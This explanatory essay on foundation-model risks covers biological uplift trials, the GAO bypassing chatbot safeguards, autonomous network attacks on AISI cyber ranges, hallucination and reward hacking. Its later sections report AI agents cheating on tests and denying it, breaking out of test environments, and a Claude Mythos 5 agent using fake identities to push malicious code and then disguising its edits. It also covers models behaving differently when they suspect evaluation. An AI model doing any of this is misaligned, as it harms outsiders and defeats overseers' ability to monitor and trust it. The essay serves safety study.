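The participants' own views are consistent with a modest effect. During the trial, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a description. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On the task of choosing the right genetic material, the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners were unlikely to notice.

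The trial may understate the danger today. It used the best models of mid-2025, and both general models and specialised biology tools have improved a great deal since then. People who are better at using models might also get more help from them. In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped, well-stocked laboratory and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

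A trial with paid volunteers also doesn't measure whether models lead more people to try to cause harm. In the formula for total harm, uplift raises $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds. But $N$ may also rise if more people try because they believe a model can guide them through anything.

### Is knowledge the obstacle?

Sceptics argue that information was never the obstacle to making such weapons. They say an attacker also needs equipment, materials, practical skill and the patience to fail many times, and a chatbot supplies none of these. The laboratory trial supports much of this argument, since models that beat experts on written tests gave beginners little help with laboratory work.

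It also contains some evidence against the argument. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, far more than the team had expected for a task that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Practical skill may therefore be a weaker barrier than sceptics assume, at least for some tasks. That would mean the existing risk was higher than they thought, but it doesn't show that models added to it.

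In the spring of 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning an attack. They randomly assigned two of the platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to one with economic damage. None of the scenarios involved biological or chemical weapons. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four platforms produced plans within 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after doing its own research and interviewing experts. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques.

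This shows that the safeguards failed, but it is much less clear how much the models added. In its web summary, GAO writes that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months. Testing that claim about uplift would require a second team working on the same scenarios with an ordinary search engine. GAO describes no such team in its summary of its methods, so "weeks or months" looks like a judgement rather than a measurement. Each platform was also tested only once, with two different scenarios, so the results can't rank the four platforms or give a failure rate.

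Saving a lot of time on planning may not matter much if the rest of an attack takes months. It matters more when an attacker acts on impulse, or when planning is most of the work.

### Attacks that take place on a computer

Hacking requires no laboratory, because an intruder on a network only types commands and reads the results, and an agent can do both. A gap may remain between written tests and practical work, but testers can measure most of it by having the agent attack a simulated network.

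In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years of human experience. By late 2025 they completed about half. AISI also measures the length of tasks models can finish, based on how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, but by May 2026 it had cut the estimate to about four months. That raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to about eightfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already far exceeded even the faster trend.

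For longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the attack improved performance by about the same amount, with no plateau observed. An attacker with more money could therefore get further with the same model.

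Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy had better defences than the earlier ranges and lacked the weakness that their builders had planted for the model to find.

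AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. The table gives typical times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
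| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The twelve runs show that a model can now do this without human help, but they are too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

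The results leave more doubt about attacks on real companies. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so they don't show what an ordinary user can get from GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

The missing security team may be the most important difference from a real attack. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on evasion, which covers the skills an intruder needs to stay unnoticed, barely changed, from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

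That last finding is in tension with OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical". OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with this rating for both models. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "hardened", since Zero Energy follows many recommended practices but is not as well defended as Irregular's most difficult targets seem to be. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

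### More flaws found and more flaws fixed

Officials say that models' skill at finding weaknesses is having an effect outside the laboratory. They point to the surging number of vulnerabilities that software makers are finding, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

More known flaws could mean more danger even if attackers exploit the same small share of them. For example, using invented numbers, if attackers exploit 1% of flaws and the yearly total doubles from 20,000 to 40,000, the number exploited doubles from 200 to 400. But most recorded flaws were reported so that they could be fixed, so much of the actual increase reflects the work of defenders.

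The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, because criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of organisations or just one. The British authorities' account of attacks changed during the autumn. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, although experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

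These statements don't necessarily conflict. Attacks that use AI can become more common because attackers have changed their tools, even if the total number of attacks barely changes. The NCSC has not published figures that would distinguish a change in tools from a rise in attacks.

According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers combine software originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a September report on the misuse of Gemini and other tools, describes the same change in its subtitle, "From Prompting to Autonomy". Agents search a network more quickly and thoroughly than people do, and they cost little to run. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups both use one such system, which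 was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

The attacks the NCSC describes exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC believes standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of them. The agents are also noisy, so a security team that is watching can easily detect them. This is consistent with the poor evasion scores in Irregular's tests. Future tools designed to be stealthier could be harder to detect.

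Foundation models have amplified the old risk of cyberattacks, mainly by letting attackers try more targets. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. The added risk falls mostly on organisations that neglect basic security. A forgotten password on an obscure server used to be fairly safe because no human attacker would bother to look for it, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

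Defenders have the same models as attackers and better access to their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI used several leading models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. Large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

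Dave Chismon, an official at the NCSC, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker also loses very little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations. And after a software maker issues a patch, every customer still has to install it. Until they do, attackers may be able to use the patch to find the flaw.

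Chismon's view seems right for organisations that are slow to install updates. It is less obviously right for a large software company, which can search its code with a better model than most criminals have and fix flaws before anyone else knows about them. That advantage lasts only as long as criminals don't have access to the best models.

### Four to seven months

Safeguards on closed models give defenders time to prepare only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay by matching each open model to an earlier closed model with similar performance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a separate estimate for the research group Epoch AI. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* added a comparison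 on three new cyber ranges.

| Estimate | Open model | Similar closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from most of 2025 | Several | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6–7 months |
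| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months |

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. By the end of the year, an open model had reached the level of a closed model from June. The delay is about a month longer if measured to November, when Kimi's developer released the weights. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. If the delay stays between four and seven months, a downloadable model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's capabilities between about March and June 2027.

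Measuring the delay in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost 28 cents. DeepSeek's model did considerably worse on long attacks, but someone looking for easy targets may prefer 45 cheap attempts to one good one. The model gave few refusals, and AISI's testers got past them by trying again.

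The argument that lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle is much weaker for hacking than for biology, because a user whose agent carries out the whole attack needs neither the knowledge nor the skill. Earlier deep learning had no working equivalent, so autonomous intrusion is a new capability, though people use it to commit existing kinds of crime.

No one has yet linked a model to a major act of terrorism, as the title of the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) implies. Casper and colleagues imagine that such an attack has happened, by cyber, biological or chemical means, and examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first attack may occur. Falsifiable predictions are useful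 in a field where recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Experts expected 27% of the beginners with models to complete the laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. AISI's chief executive expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", but two models solved it the first time anyone tested them.

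## Invented facts and behaviour nobody specified

A foundation model can also do harm when nobody attacks or misuses it. A user may trust a false answer, the model may have an ability nobody tested for, or an agent may finish its task in a way its operator never wanted.

### Guessing a birthday

An image classifier can only make a mistake by picking the wrong label from its list, but a language model can invent a false statement, such as a citation of an article nobody wrote. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

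Their explanation starts with an easier task than writing. A program receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random false ones, and has to say which are valid. A language model can do this because it gives every statement a probability. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible false statements and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid ones, the program accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

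$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the program misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's output that the program would accept. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

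The proof shows that both kinds of misclassification lead to false output. If the program accepts a false statement, the model must generate it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the program rejects a valid statement, the model has given it too little probability. In a well-calibrated model, most of the missing probability goes to other unlikely statements, and nearly all of those are false when there are far more false statements than valid ones. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the mixture.

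Models rarely make errors they can easily detect, such as spelling mistakes. Birthdays are different because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If a person's birthday is not in the training data, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

A method due to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next sighting should have about a one in five chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorized the birthdays that occur once, but their number indicates how many others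 are missing from the data.

The exact theorem is a little weaker. For $N$ training examples and a share $s$ that occur once, it guarantees with 99% probability that

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s = 20\%$ and perfect calibration, this gives about 19% for a billion examples but 8% for a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that did not allow the model to answer "I don't know".

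This argument assumes error-free training data, and the errors in real data would lead to more mistakes. But the argument applies only to calibrated models, and later training often makes a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

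### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to admit ignorance more often, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave it partial credit.

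They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. A threshold of 50% means losing one point for each error, and a threshold of 90% means losing nine. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of two points, but its formula gives three.)

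In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

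Both models are now out of date, and OpenAI chose questions that earlier models had found difficult, so these aren't the error rates of current models in everyday use. No single rate would describe everyday use, because a model that rarely errs on famous people may still invent the title of an obscure dissertation.

### Cases that never happened

The best record of harm comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case over an injury on a flight, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and its answer was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions from several countries that dealt with invented citations or similar material.

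The database is good evidence that the problem is common, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI. Lawyers are also supposed to check their citations, and their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no opponent checking the answer.

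Fabrication is probably better described as an amplified risk than as a new one, despite IBM's label. Kalai and colleagues' proof traces false output to ordinary misclassification, a familiar error in machine learning. But the error now looks like finished work, and a person may need an hour in a law library to find it.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Steinhardt's early warning about hacking and deception relied on the idea that larger models can acquire abilities abruptly. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic, which jumped at 13 billion parameters.

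Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can create such a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the test accepts only a perfect answer, the score is

$$p^{10}$$

As $p$ rises from 60% to 80% to 99%, the score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 90%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model was improving all along.

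To test this, the team scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, instead of accepting only perfect answers, and the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. The team also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

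Their reply is convincing about many of the graphs but much less reassuring about risk, because in practice people often care about the harsh metric, which gives no partial credit. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps has not finished the attack. If the steps are independent and an agent completes each with probability 90%, it finishes all 32 about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes about 52% of the time. A tester who had measured the success rate of each step would have predicted the improvement, but only if somebody had thought to test that attack.

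Forecasts based on smooth curves can also get the speed wrong, as when AISI had to halve its estimate of how long cyber abilities take to double. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among its limitations that relevant "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, may be even harder to forecast because there is no obvious smooth quantity to measure in advance.

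Unplanned abilities are a new risk with foundation models, even if most of them develop gradually. More training made an ImageNet classifier better at recognizing its 1,000 categories but could not enable it to write malware.

### The boat that went in circles

Earlier neural networks already did things their developers had not intended. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for its score, which it earned by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

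Likewise, when developers reward a language model for passing automatic tests, it may write a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its November 2026 results, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

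Differences this large suggest that current methods don't have to produce frequent cheating. But an average of 0.8% could mean cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and none in the other 24, so the average would understate the risk for a business whose work resembles that scenario. Cheating is also common on harder tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models in an AISI test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

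The boat could do no damage outside its game, but an agent with network access can damage other systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems. According to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, they did so only to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Foundation models therefore amplify the risk of reward hacking, mostly by increasing its severity.

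### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour with no obvious connection to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned politics, ethics or AI. The team then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for. On eight questions the team had selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

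The code alone was not enough to cause this, because the same code did not have the effect when the team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on the original requests seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. Unlike a jailbroken model, it still refused many harmful requests.

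The team picked questions that brought the behaviour out, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary conversations. The effect was also weaker in most of the smaller open models they tested. Even so, an equivalent in earlier deep learning is hard to find. Fine-tuning an image classifier on mislabelled dog breeds would make it bad at recognising dog breeds, and perhaps at classifying other pictures, but it had no general character that the training could change. A company that adapts a foundation model with a flawed dataset may now have to check behaviour that has nothing to do with the data.

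### An agent acts against strangers

The July 2026 incident at AISI is the best-documented case of an agent taking harmful action against people nobody had asked it to target. AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks where they had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

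On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

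Agents took 19 actions beyond the task, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way again, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

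AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But an agent also went too far in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

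Anthropic had separately found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests by another evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts falsely described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which makes the models' behaviour more excusable than it was at AISI. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious, although most of those transcripts presumably came from tests in which agents had no internet access.

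### Would it have stopped if it had known?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack with simulated websites and tools. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The team edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

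After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked directly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked when it resumed the task, including in every run with all 16 additions. After the team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's stated reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found favoured continuing the attack. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but had no access to the training data that could confirm it. The team also relied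 heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they answered, when questioned, that attacking would cause real harm. This result depends on the question's wording, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

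The team also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
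| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. OpenAI's later models in the table attacked more often. Among Anthropic's models, the attack rate fell sharply after Mythos 5.

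### When a model suspects a test

The fall at Anthropic may not hold outside tests, because the newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

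A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual if it recognises an alignment evaluation, or worse if it believes its surroundings are fake and nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 called real people simulated.

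If a model suspects an alignment evaluation in a share $a$ of test runs, misbehaves at rate $r_1$ in those and at rate $r_0$ in the others, a tester observes

$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model treated 96% of test runs as likely alignment evaluations and never misbehaved in them, but misbehaved in 60% of the others. The tester would see misbehaviour in $0.04 \times 60\%$, or 2.4%, of all runs, and could not tell from that figure alone that the two groups differed.

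Looking only at the other 4% of runs doesn't solve the problem, because those runs would be few and probably unlike the rest, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. More realistic tests would help, but AISI's most realistic test reached real people.

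Foundation models introduce a risk that earlier deep learning did not have: a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers could overestimate an ImageNet classifier by testing it on pictures too similar to its training set, but the classifier did not change its behaviour because it was being tested. The new risk also makes other risks harder to measure, because much of the evidence about current models comes from tests.

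Anthropic faced this difficulty when it assessed how much harm misaligned models could do. In its August report, it argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated. It lists as limitations that models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not test the models. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed. The argument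 from limited abilities will need better evidence for each more capable model.
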